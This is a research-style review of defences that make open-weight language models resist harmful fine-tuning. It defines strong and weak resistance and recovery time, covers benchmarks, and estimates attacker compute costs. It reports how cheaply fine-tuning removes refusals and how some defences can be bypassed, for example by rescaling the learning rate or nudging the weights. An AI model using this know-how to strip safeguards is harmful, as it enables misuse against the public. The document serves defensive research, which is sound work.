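# Weak and strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning: making misuse of open models expensive or impossible

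## Why released models need protection against further training

Model immunisation changes an AI model before release so that later training for harmful purposes fails or requires substantial resources. It matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, and some also keep dangerous material out of its training data. Anyone with the files can undo that work by training the model further, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, define immunisation as making a model harder to fine-tune towards a target task, here harmful behaviour, while it keeps its general abilities and can still learn harmless tasks.

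### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, a computer compares these predictions with real text and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

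Training lowers the loss in small moves called gradient steps. In each step, the computer calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. It then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the slope times a setting called the learning rate.

How large a step a trainer can take without raising the loss depends on the loss's curvature, which is how sharply it bends around the current weights. In a toy model with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 5)², the loss at w = 3 is 4 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 3.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. With a learning rate of 1, the step overshoots to w = 7, where the loss is 4 again, and any larger learning rate raises the loss. One group of defences tries to exploit this dependence on curvature.

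In practice, each training step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the dataset is called an epoch. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used 9,000 examples in batches of eight, so each epoch took 1,125 steps and the full run of three epochs took 3,375.

Fine-tuning is this same process, but it starts from a finished model instead of random numbers and uses a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For each frozen matrix W that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. The user can later add BA into W permanently, which leaves an ordinary model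 that runs no slower than before. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, W can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) has about 98,000. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file that stores the change from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and these reductions don't depend on what the training data contain.

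### Refusal training and why it comes off

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so developers add refusal training. The simplest form is fine-tuning on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores become the reward for further training.

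Neither procedure makes the refusals permanent. They are stored in the model's weights, and further training on different examples can remove them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) collects early evidence that this takes little data or money. One team undid the safety training of eight models with 100 question-and-answer pairs. Others brought refusal rates close to zero across several of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Even harmless instruction data can weaken refusals. These figures come from 2023 and the models of that time, so they indicate the rough scale of the effort rather than the current price.

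To explain why fine-tuning can remove safeguards so cheaply, Rosati and colleagues point to analyses by Jain and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, which both found that only a small number of neurons contribute to safe behaviour. According to Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper around abilities that remain intact, so an attacker only has to remove the wrapper, not teach the model anything new. Protecting those neurons does not seem to help, because fine-tuning still undid the refusals when Wei's team froze them.

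In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and found 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of these models are for role-play, fiction or research, and the search found none built explicitly for fraud or other crime. The counts are evidence of demand for models without refusals, but little evidence of how much harm those models do.

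A developer can also try to ensure that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, either by filtering its training data or by unlearning, which is extra training meant to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. Harmful fine-tuning can undo this too by restoring the knowledge, a process researchers call relearning. Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearned models recovered the lost material after fine-tuning on the original data or on loosely related text. They also cite research on models' internal mechanisms suggesting that many unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

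### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. The customer uploads data and the provider runs the training. The provider can screen the data, monitor how customers use the finished model and close accounts. Nguyen and colleagues describe the typical danger as a batch of harmful examples mixed into otherwise ordinary customer data. In studies reviewed by Rosati and colleagues, as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface in 2023. But a provider that discovers such a weakness can fix it the same day.

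No such correction is possible with open weights. Anyone who has the files can choose the training data, loss, learning rate and number of steps, and no one else sees the run. Theft and leaks have the same effect as publication. Meta gave its first Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to argue that developers should plan for the weights of capable models getting out eventually. Licences and export controls can still deter some people once the weights are out, but any technical protection must be built into the weights themselves.

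The defender acts once, before release, while the attacker has the defended weights and can decide afterwards how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defender cannot overcome this disadvantage by also training for longer, because the defender's effort is fixed at release and the attacker can choose a training budget in response. Immunisation therefore has to withstand training that its designers will never observe and cannot interrupt.

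### From self-destructing models to immunisation

The idea goes back to 2022, when Henderson and colleagues first circulated their paper on "self-destructing models". They proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes as much data, computing or skill as building a model from scratch, while it stays useful for its intended tasks. This is a modest aim, because the harmful task remains achievable and the attacker loses only the head start that the released model would have given. They tested the idea on a very small text classifier, using a method that simulates the attack during training.

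Two years later, Rosati and colleagues extended the idea to models that generate text and set out four conditions a defence would have to satisfy. They chose the word "immunization" over "self-destruction" because some developers want people to go on fine-tuning their models for harmless purposes, and some may need the model to keep working after a harmful training attempt.

The first requirement is resistance, which means that harmful training should not push the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has set in advance. Resistance is strong if the model stays within that level however long the attacker trains, and weak if the attacker can exceed it only by spending more than they have.

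Stability means that the immunised model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It should also be no easier to trick into misbehaviour through prompting.

Immunisation must generalise because the defender will almost never have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation means that a model immunised with some examples of a harm, such as toxic text, resists training on other examples of the same harm. Cross-domain generalisation means that the model also resists training on a different harm, such as answers to criminal questions. The framework leaves open how much generalisation to expect.

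Trainability means that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But they warn that without it, ordinary users would have good reason to look for ways to break the defence. Nguyen's 2026 definition includes trainability.

A defence has to meet conditions other than resistance because resistance alone is trivial to achieve. A developer could replace every weight with a random number, which would give an attacker no advantage. But the model would be useless to everyone else too, and users would move to another one, quite possibly one with no protection. A defence may still make the model lose its capabilities when someone trains it on harmful data, because Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the resulting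 model is both harmful and still capable.

In a small demonstration, Rosati and colleagues immunised a Llama 2 chat model and then trained it on harmful questions and answers. After 75 steps, it was no more harmful than the original model had been before any attack. Its loss on ordinary reference text had also stayed steady before the attack began. But the immunised model could not learn a harmless task (turning sentences about video games into structured data), and under harmful training its answers became strings of unconnected words. The defence failed completely at higher learning rates. Rosati and colleagues presented the demonstration as an illustration of how to test the conditions for immunisation, and said it established neither strong nor weak resistance.

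Researchers use different labels for the same kind of protection and have not settled on one. "Tamper resistance" is another name for much the same goal, and Tamirisa and colleagues used it for a well-known method, TAR, in a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues list TAR among immunisation methods, while Zloczower and colleagues include it in a survey of defences against "malicious fine-tuning".

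### The datasets and scores

To test protections against harmful fine-tuning, researchers need harmful training data, a way to score harm, and a check that the model still works.

To build the *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected questions designed to provoke bad behaviour, had a language model answer them, and paid people to label each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories, from animal abuse to terrorism. The larger of its two releases has 99,734 distinct pairs built on 16,851 questions, and about 55 per cent of the labels are "unsafe". Researchers simulate an attack by fine-tuning a model on unsafe pairs, then test it on held-out questions. The labels are noisy, as annotators agreed on safe or unsafe about 82 per cent of the time. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to new policies, describes some of the categories, such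 as controversial politics, as broad and subjective. Failing on BeaverTails shows that a model has lost its refusals, but not that it could help anyone do something catastrophic. The answers in the smaller release average about 61 words, which is too short to give much expert instruction.

StrongREJECT scores the replies. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because earlier scoring methods often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker, including gibberish. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

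(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness rescales to 0.75 and 0.5 and so scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with no specific or convincing content. This suits the study of immunisation, where a defended model may well respond to attack by producing nonsense. There are two versions of the judge: a written rubric for a large commercial model, and a small open model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to imitate the rubric's scores. Zloczower and colleagues use the small one.

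WMDP-Bio measures a model's knowledge, regardless of whether the model would refuse to share it. It is the biology part of the benchmark introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the questions cover precursors to it, closely related material and components of it, and Li and colleagues removed anything sensitive or under export control. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. In studies of relearning, a score that rises again during fine-tuning indicates that erased knowledge is returning.

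MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is used to check a model's ordinary ability. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing stability by comparing MMLU scores before and after immunisation. The test is just as useful during an attack, when a falling harm score can mean either that the model has gone back to refusing or that it can no longer write a sensible answer. Zloczower and colleagues therefore average MMLU with three other tests and record the result alongside harmfulness during training.

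## What strong and weak resistance mean exactly

A harmfulness score describes a model at one point in its training, but a claim of resistance must cover how that score changes as an attacker keeps training the model. The claim therefore depends on the limit set for the score, how long the score stays within that limit, and which attacks the claim covers. The formal definitions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* need some correction before anyone can test a model against them.

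### The two formulas

Both definitions use a function f, which scores how harmful a model's output is, and a harm threshold φ, the highest score the defender accepts. M\*[t] is the immunised model after an attacker has trained it for t steps on harmful data. The definitions assume that the released model, M\*[0], already scores at or below φ.

The formula for strong resistance is

f(M\*[t]) ≤ φ for every t in T

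where T is the set of training steps under consideration. The score must stay within the threshold at every one of those steps. The printed formula for weak resistance is

max_t f(M\*[t]) ≤ φ

According to the surrounding text, the defender wants to maximise the number of steps an attacker needs to push the model's score above φ, until the attack costs more than the attacker can pay. Read literally, however, the formula requires the highest score the model reaches at any step to be no greater than φ. All the other scores must then be within the threshold too, so this is the same as the strong condition.

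A few months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) gave a clearer version in *Representation Noising*. They count an attack as successful once the score exceeds φ, and the defender's aim is to maximise the minimum number of steps this takes. A defence is viable if it forces the attacker to take more steps than their time or computing resources allow. This version has no separate category for strong resistance and aims only to increase the number of steps an attack needs.

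### Recovery time

Both definitions become precise when they refer to recovery time, written τ:

τ = the smallest t for which f(M\*[t]) > φ

If no such step exists, τ is infinite and resistance is called strong. Resistance is weak if τ is finite but taking τ steps requires more than B, the attacker's budget of data, computing, skill and time.

Weak resistance is therefore always relative to an attacker's budget. If a model passes the threshold after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, it resists an attacker who can run only 1,000 steps but not one who can run 3,000. A claim that a model is "weakly resistant" is incomplete unless it states the budget.

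In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define a similar recovery time using the loss on the attacker's data instead of harmfulness. It is the first step at which the average loss falls to a chosen level, and it is infinite if that never happens. Loss is easier to handle in proofs, but a model can sometimes reach a low loss by memorising the attacker's examples without learning to answer new harmful questions, so the two versions of recovery time can differ.

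Their definition averages the loss over the random choices within an attack, such as the order of the examples, and this average can hide an attack that works. Suppose half of all runs reach a loss of zero and the other half stay at 0.5. The average never falls below 0.25, so for a target loss of 0.01 the recovery time is infinite. Yet an attacker who runs the attack twice has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Reports of recovery time should therefore include the share of runs that succeeded.

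Harmfulness can also rise and then fall. Suppose the score passes φ at step 200 and drops back below it at step 900 because the model has begun to produce nonsense. An evaluator who checks only the end of a 1,000-step run will record the model as safe. But the attacker can save a copy at step 200 and stop there, so recovery time has to mean the first crossing. Researchers can miss a short crossing if they test the model only occasionally. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy every 25 steps, and they warn that a score above the threshold at one check may not stay there.

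### What "never" has to cover

The meaning of strong resistance depends on which steps T contains. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* is inconsistent about this, because it introduces T as the attacker's compute budget but then describes strong resistance as a defence against unlimited training steps. If T ends at step 10,000, a model whose defence fails at step 10,001 still satisfies the formula, even though it has only weak resistance against a budget of 10,000 steps. Strong resistance means more than this only if T includes every possible number of steps.

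But unlimited training steps don't fit the paper's description of the attacker, who cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch. The paper leaves richer attackers to policies that control access to computing. Someone with no limit on training could ignore the released weights and train a harmful model from scratch, and no change to those weights could stop them. A claim of strong resistance can therefore only cover training that starts from the released weights and follows specified rules.

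An experiment also cannot show that recovery time is infinite. If a run ends after 10,000 steps without passing the threshold, the result is censored, meaning it shows only that τ is greater than 10,000. The 2024 paper accepts this limit and expects that demonstrating strong resistance will require a theoretical proof. It expects that demonstrating even weak resistance will require much longer runs than its own, with many kinds of training and many settings.

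### Which attacks the claim covers

Recovery time depends on both the model and the attack. Rosati and colleagues specify an attack by the weights it trains, its optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights), its step size (the learning rate) and how it samples examples. Changing any of these can change τ.

They then consider certificates, which are proven lower limits on recovery time. An attack-relative certificate holds for one specified attack, while a robust certificate holds for every attack in a stated family. A robust certificate therefore cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest attack in that family.

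One of their examples shows how much depends on the details. A tiny model has two weights, a and b. Its input X is either −1 or +1, its output is abX, and the attacker wants it to output X. The loss is

½(ab − 1)²

which is zero when ab = 1. The slope of the loss is (ab − 1)b with respect to a, and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. The attacker trains the model by gradient descent, which simply repeats ordinary gradient steps.

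Suppose the defender releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, so it outputs 0 for every input. The slope for a is −1 and the slope for b is 0, so the attack succeeds in one step of size 1, which moves a to 1 and reduces the loss to zero.

Now suppose both weights start at 0. This model also outputs 0 for every input, so no test of its outputs could distinguish it from the previous one. But both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

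If both weights start at 0.01, the slopes are tiny but not zero. With a step size of 0.1, the weights grow by about 10 per cent per step at first, and the loss drops below 0.01 at step 57. The exact count depends a little on what counts as success, since ab passes 0.9 at step 59 and the loss falls below 0.001 at step 63. With a loss below 0.01 as the criterion, the recovery times are:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Step size 1 | Step size 0.1 |
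|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 step | 13 steps |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 7 steps | 57 steps |
| (0, 0) | never | never |

The model that starts at (0, 0) has an infinite recovery time under plain gradient descent with any step size. But it can still learn the task if an attacker first adds 0.01 to each weight, which then takes only 57 more steps at the smaller step size. Almost any small random change would also work, because the loss decreases in some directions away from (0, 0). Starting very close to zero adds little protection, since each tenfold reduction in both starting weights adds only about 24 steps at a step size of 0.1.

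Large models have regions that resemble the neighbourhood of (0, 0). Nguyen and colleagues try to move a model onto a plateau, where the slopes of the harmful loss are small. They point out that small slopes do not mean the model is close to learning the harmful task. In the toy model, for example, the slopes are zero at (0, 0) but the loss is still 0.5. Small slopes can delay an attack without preventing it, as in the (0.01, 0.01) model.

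Rosati and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. They froze Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and trained one matrix on top of it to sort news stories into four topics, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. The matrix started at zero, and a fixed multiplier s reduced the signal that reached it. They tried 14 values of s, and the released models' outputs were identical for all of them. At a learning rate of 0.1, the median run reached 70 per cent accuracy at the first step when s was 1 and at step 306 when s was 0.02. When s was 0.015 or less, no run reached 70 per cent within 500 steps.

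The censored results from this experiment look the same but have different causes. Recovery time in this set-up is roughly proportional to 1/s², so the model with s = 0.015 would have passed the threshold at about step 540, shortly after the runs ended. An attacker could also cancel the delay by dividing the learning rate by s². With s = 0, however, the slopes are zero and the attack can never work. Rosati and colleagues do not claim that this model would also resist other changes to its weights.

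A claim of resistance can therefore be limited or unlimited in time, and it can cover one attack or a whole family:

| | One specified attack | Every attack in a stated family |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to T steps** | This attack does not pass the threshold within T steps | Even the fastest attack in the family needs more than T steps |
| **Any number of steps** | This attack never passes the threshold | No attack in the family ever passes the threshold |

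The model at (0, 0) meets the most demanding description, in the bottom right, if the family of attacks contains only plain gradient descent with different step sizes, but not if it also includes an attack that starts with a random nudge. A claim of "strong resistance" therefore means little unless it specifies the family.

Most experimental results belong in the top row. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), for example, tests a gate that blocks training updates from examples it classifies as harmful. In six tested settings, harmful fine-tuning did not raise the attack success rate. The gate's cut-off was fixed in advance at a level that blocked every example in the defender's harmful reference set. These results cover only those settings and do not establish what would happen if an attacker trained for longer or found a way around the gate.

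How wide the family should be depends on whom the defender wants to stop. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) distinguishes a "safety regime" from a "security regime". In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to remove. A claim about common training settings may be enough here. In the security regime, the defender faces motivated attackers with varying skill and money, who can choose whichever attack works best. A useful family must therefore include attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, defenders should develop and test such attacks themselves.

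Weak resistance depends on the cheapest attack, which may not be the one with the fewest training steps. Suppose one attack takes 50 steps at $20 each and another takes 500 steps at $1 each. The first costs $1,000 and the second $500, so a defender who studied only the first would wrongly conclude that the model was safe from someone with $600. Rosati and colleagues count training steps only after any preparatory change to the weights, but they note that a claim about total computing cost has to include the preparation.

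### Choosing the harm threshold

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests two ways to set φ. Under the strict option, φ is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. Under the lenient option, φ is the harmfulness of an undefended model after a successful attack, and the defended model only has to end up less harmful than that. The paper doesn't count the lenient option as a real defence, but suggests it could be an initial goal for research on difficult datasets.

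The choice of threshold can change whether a defence counts as successful. *Representation Noising* tested RepNoise, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text, on a Llama 2 chat model. Before any attack, a harmfulness classifier gave the original model an average score of 0.05. Six attacks then used 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples at three learning rates. They raised the undefended model's scores to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's scores ended between 0.08 and 0.13. All six attacks on the RepNoise model therefore succeeded under the strict threshold of 0.05 and failed under the lenient one.

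The result was different when the attacks trained the model to continue toxic text. The original model's toxicity score was 0.24 before the attacks, and the RepNoise model scored between 0.00 and 0.07 after them, so it passed under both thresholds. These scores were measured at the end of each attack, so they don't rule out that the model crossed a threshold earlier.

Neither threshold corresponds to a known amount of real-world harm. The strict one leaves no room for measurement error, so a small random difference could turn a pass into a failure. Under the lenient one, a model would pass with a score of 0.46 if the same attack took the undefended model to 0.47. Averages also hide how harm is distributed across answers. A mean of 0.12 could come from slightly risky answers to every question, or from fully harmful answers to about one question in eight. The second model might be far more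 useful to an attacker, who can ask again or choose the questions it answers well. A threshold for a dangerous capability should be set where the model starts to give real help, and a general harmfulness score may not show where that is.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines immunisation by comparing the difficulty of two training jobs, rather than by setting a harm threshold. It studies attackers who use linear probing, which means they train a linear classifier on the model's features without changing its feature extractor. The model counts as immunised if training on its features is harder than training on the raw input for the harmful task, and no harder for other tasks. An attacker would therefore do better without the immunised model. But this definition doesn't guarantee any absolute level of protection. If the harmful task is easy to learn from the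 raw input, an attacker could still learn it from an immunised model's features with little compute.

### Models that become useless

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, a small demonstration with Llama 2 used GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The threshold was the original model's average, 1.22. The immunised model also scored 1.22 after the attack, because its garbled answers counted as harmless. This was a good outcome for preventing misuse, since the attacker gained nothing, but a model that had kept both its refusals and its abilities could have received the same score.

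In their study of convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence. They track each run until the model exceeds 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio or its perplexity doubles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a sharp rise is a sign of collapse. They report the number of steps to whichever comes first, so the same number can describe a successful attack or a successful defence. At one learning rate, an undefended Llama 3.1 model reached 61 per cent in 10 steps, so the attack succeeded. An unlearned version protected by their method, SpecDef, is also listed at 10 steps, but its perplexity had doubled and its accuracy was about 20 per cent. It had collapsed without passing the harm threshold, so ten steps is the recovery time only for the undefended model.

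The opposite case is a model that passes φ but has lost most of its abilities. The basic formula counts this as a successful attack. Whether it is dangerous depends on the harm. Abusive messages require little ability, but useful help with a weapon would require a great deal. For harms that depend on ability, the definition of success should follow Zloczower and colleagues and require the attacked model to remain capable as well:

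f(M\*[t]) > φ and g(M\*[t]) ≥ g_min

g measures ordinary ability, and g_min is the lowest level at which the model would still be useful to the attacker. Both conditions must hold at the same step. In their work on certificates, Rosati and colleagues allow for a similar restriction by counting only attacks that keep the loss of useful ability within a fixed limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also defines resistance by the number of steps needed for harmful training that does not damage the model's original performance.

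This extra condition can lengthen the measured recovery time but never shorten it, so defenders have an incentive to set g_min too high. An attack that leaves the model somewhat damaged could still make it dangerous, yet would wrongly count as a failure if g_min were too high. For a weapons-related claim, the right minimum might be based on performance on relevant scientific tasks, even if the model has become worse at everything else.

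The stability condition rules out a model with random weights, but such a model may not resist harmful training anyway. *Representation Noising* tested one that had a harmfulness score of 0.00 before training. It scored between 0.46 and 0.49 after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and between 0.82 and 0.86 after 10,000, which was higher than the undefended chat model under the same attacks. It had learned to imitate the text in the dataset.

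A randomly initialised model looked much more resistant in a test by Rosati and colleagues that required correct answers. They measured how many training steps BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, needed to learn to separate two kinds of news story. With random weights, it had not reached the required accuracy and loss after 1,000 steps. A pretrained version that had learned the task and then gone through unlearning recovered in about 252 steps on average. The random model had no useful knowledge to build on, whereas in the earlier experiment imitating harmful text had been enough to raise the classifier's score.

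## How data and compute budgets define the attacker

Recovery time is measured in training steps, but an attacker's budget consists of money, data, skill and time. To decide whether a defence provides weak resistance, a defender has to convert steps into those resources. The conversion depends on how large each step is, how many failed runs precede a successful one, and what else the attacker has to buy or know.

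### The parts of a budget

Henderson and colleagues count three things an attacker must supply: data, computing and talent. Each includes several separate costs.

An attacker's data budget consists of the distinct harmful examples used for training and those held out to check whether training is working. Henderson and colleagues limited how many training examples their simulated attacker had, but let it use the whole evaluation set to choose its settings. This favoured the attacker, because a real one with 50 examples might have to hold some of them out for checking.

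The compute needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it trains on. A step on eight short answers uses far less compute than a step on 64 long ones, so "500 steps" is a poor measure of compute without the batch size and example length. Total tokens are a better unit because, for a given model, compute is roughly proportional to them.

Failed runs also use up the attacker's compute budget. Henderson and colleagues allowed 50 tuning runs, which varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and which layers stayed frozen. If each run lasts 1,000 steps and only the last one works, that run's recovery time is at most 1,000 steps, but the attacker has trained for about 50,000 steps in total.

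Hardware matters mainly because the model has to fit in memory. Export controls on advanced chips can make pretraining harder, but Henderson and colleagues argue that the controls do much less to stop fine-tuning. People can fine-tune even very large models on ordinary hardware by storing each weight in eight or even four bits and training only small adapters. Customers of a fine-tuning service typically pay by the token instead of supplying their own hardware.

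Skill can sometimes replace computing. For example, an attacker who understood the delay in the Pythia experiment could cancel it by changing the learning rate. Money can also save some time, since ten rented chips can do in about an hour what one chip does in ten hours. Collecting specialist data is harder to speed up, as is learning to judge whether the model's answers are right.

### When data is the scarce item

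*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker has a limited compute budget but enough harmful data. The assumption about data is fair for attacks that remove a model's refusals, because the BeaverTails dataset alone contains tens of thousands of unsafe answers and some attacks have needed only 100 examples.

Expert knowledge is harder to collect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI attacked its own open model before release. They say that specialists must carefully select the training data for the most advanced abilities. Some of their own biology datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has.

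Henderson and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage differently when data is scarce and when it is plentiful. With scarce data, the advantage is a better result from the same examples:

data advantage = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

The released model and a randomly initialised one are scored after training on the same n examples, with the same allowance for tuning. Suppose 100 examples bring the released model to 85 per cent accuracy and the random one to 60 per cent. Starting from the released weights then gains the attacker 25 percentage points, and an ideal defence would reduce that gain to zero or less.

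With plentiful data, even a random model may eventually learn the task, so the released weights mainly save computing:

compute advantage = cost of reaching score p from random weights − cost of reaching it from the released weights

If the random model needs 1,000 hours on one chip and the released model needs 10, the released weights save 990 chip-hours. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data advantage and left the compute advantage for later work.

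A shortage of data protects a model only if the harmful task takes many examples to learn. Henderson and colleagues treated identifying the subject's gender in professional biographies as the harmful task. With the original text, a randomly initialised model could do this with over 90 per cent accuracy after ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that a defence could remove. They had to replace the gendered pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the experiment useful.

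Three passes over 9,000 examples take as much computing as one pass over 27,000 different examples, but provide less information. Repetition may be enough if the model already has the dangerous ability and only needs to stop refusing, since every example trains the same change. If the model lacks the knowledge, it can learn from each example only what that example contains, and further passes may only help it memorise the wording. An attacker in this position could have almost unlimited computing and still fail for lack of data, so a defence that raises the number of distinct examples needed might stop someone who could easily run more training steps.

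Reinforcement learning loosens this limit. The model generates its own attempts and training rewards the good ones, so a single task can produce many different training texts. Wallace and colleagues used only 264 challenges for cybersecurity training. The attacker still needs suitable tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts, but not a written answer for every step of training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* does not cover reinforcement learning, so a data budget based on its framework could underestimate what an attacker can do with a small dataset.

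### What a training run costs

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Processing each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradients takes about four more. LoRA doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights, so it needs about four operations in total instead of six. This cuts compute by about a third, a much smaller saving than LoRA makes in memory.

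Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 9,000 examples that average 200 tokens each would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations for three passes, or 5.4 million tokens. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 11 minutes. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about 36 cents.

The table compares this run with larger ones on the same model. The example length, chip speed, rental price and pretraining token count are assumptions, and the other figures are calculated.

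| Training | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 examples, three passes | 5.4 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 11 minutes | $0.36 |
| Fifty such runs, to tune the settings | 270 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | $18 |
| One long fine-tuning run | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours | $20 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57 years | $1 million |

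Full fine-tuning of a model this size may need more memory than one chip has. Using several chips shortens the run but keeps the total chip-hours about the same. The costs in the table exclude salaries, data collection and testing, and the pretraining estimate also excludes failed runs. Every cost in the table is proportional to the rental price.

With eight examples in a batch, each step covers 1,600 tokens and takes about a fifth of a second. If a defence increases recovery time from 100 steps to 10,000, the attack's cost rises a hundredfold, but only from about one cent to about one dollar. The defence would have to hold for more than 9 million steps before the attacker had spent $1,000 on computing alone. A model 100 times larger would multiply these costs by 100, so the 10,000-step attack would still cost only about $107.

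A large percentage increase in training time can cost an attacker very little money. For small and medium-sized models, a lack of data or skill may be a much bigger obstacle than the cost of an ordinary training run.

### The price of a substitute

An attacker does not have to break the protected model if another one would serve just as well. The cost of obtaining the harmful ability is therefore

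the lower of: the cost of breaking the defence, and the cost of an equally useful substitute

An attacker's substitute for the protected model might be an unprotected open model, a model trained from scratch, or a distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate a capable model's outputs. If breaking the defence costs $5 million but building a comparable model costs $1 million, the defence can cost the attacker at most $1 million. Making it stronger would not help against someone who can build the substitute.

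The cost of training from scratch varies greatly with the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the arithmetic above, the computing for an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $1 million. The upper limit on what immunisation can achieve is therefore much lower for a small model than for a very large one.

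Researchers usually exclude attackers who could afford to produce a substitute model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with limited compute and gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes anyone who would use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because that attacker could train a model without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues' study of convergence-rate control excludes attackers who can afford to train from scratch or distil the model.

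A wide range of budgets lies between what a short fine-tuning run needs and what training a substitute model needs. One per cent of the pretraining run in the table would cost about $10,000 and provide 28,000 times as much compute as three passes over the 9,000 examples. An attacker with that budget could not train a comparable model from scratch, but could attack the protected one for far longer than 500 steps.

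A threat model that excludes rich attackers must also account for free substitutes. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one, and the same applies to immunising a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap persists, an unprotected model could match the general abilities of a protected frontier model within about a year of its release. Models with similar general abilities can still differ on the harmful task, so it might not be a full substitute.

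### Kinds of attacker

RAND's report on protecting model weights from theft sorts cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The levels mark points on a continuous scale and describe hacking rather than fine-tuning. But they give specific amounts of money, time and labour, which many threat models for harmful fine-tuning lack.

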